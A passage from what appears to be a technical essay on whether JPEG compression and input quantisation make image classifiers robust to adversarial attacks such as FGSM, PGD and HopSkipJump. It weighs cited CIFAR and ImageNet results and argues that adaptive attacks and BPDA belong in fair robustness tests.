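- **ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.** Accuracy under FGSM on compressed images was 8.5 per cent. For uncompressed images the text gives 23.4 per cent and the results table 10.0 per cent, so the effect could be large or very small. Under PGD it went the other way, with 0.01 per cent for uncompressed images and 4.7 per cent for compressed ones.
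- **Six adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100.** Accuracy under PGD was between 4.5 and 8.2 percentage points lower on compressed images. The paper does not give these networks' accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so part of the loss may come from compression alone.

The theoretical argument does not settle whether quantising the input makes a classifier robust. It assumes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change with the image, and derives a maximum distance to the decision boundary. But such a limit guarantees a minimum distance, because scores that change slowly need a larger change in the image to reverse their order. JPEG also does not satisfy the assumption, because its output jumps at rounding thresholds.

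When a service compresses incoming pictures, by contrast, all of an attacker's changes have to pass through the compressor. The paper also tests compression after the attack. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, compressing images that FGSM had already altered raised accuracy from 23.4 to 45.9 per cent. Like the studies of 2016 and 2017, this shows that JPEG undoes some perturbations that were computed without accounting for it.

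Rounding can bring the nearest adversarial image closer or move it further away, depending on where the thresholds fall. In the two-pixel example, rounding reduced the distance from 56.6 to 38.9 grey levels. If the label changed at a sum of 292, rounding would increase the distance from 65.1 to 69.6 grey levels, because two values of 145.7 would add up to less than 292. For photographs, the best evidence that rounding can reduce the distance comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, whose informed attack ended closer to the originals with JPEG or 4-bit rounding than HopSkipJump did without preprocessing. But these are only the distances that the attacks reached, and a better attack on the unprotected network might have reversed the order.

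### The case for quantising anyway

Rounding takes very little computation and works with a trained network, and many services already compress pictures. Its main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. In Dong and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, JPEG compression reduced this accuracy much less than rounding did.

Quantising the input stops many attackers who do not adapt to it, including those who prepare an adversarial image on a substitute network and submit it once, and those who run the boundary attack or HopSkipJump with default settings. Ran and Zhao's results suggest that this benefit extends to recent models. Quantisation could be worthwhile wherever most attackers use ready-made tools.

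Rounding probably also raises the number of queries that a label-only attacker needs, though the experiments mostly measure the distance reached after a fixed number of queries, not the number needed to reach a given distance. After the same number of queries, even LF-BA's adversarial images were further from the originals with rounding than without it. But an attacker who has identified the transformation and can use an informed attack may not need the extra queries.

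Athalye and colleagues object to counting such delays as robustness. They write that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the first defence is no more robust. That is right about $\rho$, which does not depend on the attacker's effort. The argument is less decisive for someone running a service, who can limit queries but not what the attacker does on their own computer. A defence that multiplies the queries needed could make an attack too expensive or too conspicuous, provided that the attacker has no copy of the network to practise on.

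The greater danger is that rounding also leads defenders to overestimate their classifier's robustness. A team that adds JPEG to its pipeline and tests it with the standard boundary attack will measure a large improvement, but most of it disappears when the attack uses low-frequency noise or longer steps. A fairer test would include both changes and BPDA, and keep the closest adversarial image that any attack finds for each photograph.

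Adversarial training does more than quantisation to increase the distance between an image and its adversarial versions, at least on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Chen, Wu and colleagues measured 45.5 per cent accuracy for an adversarially trained network when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Rounding the input to 8 levels before passing it to the same network raised this to 46.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.3 to 86.5 per cent.
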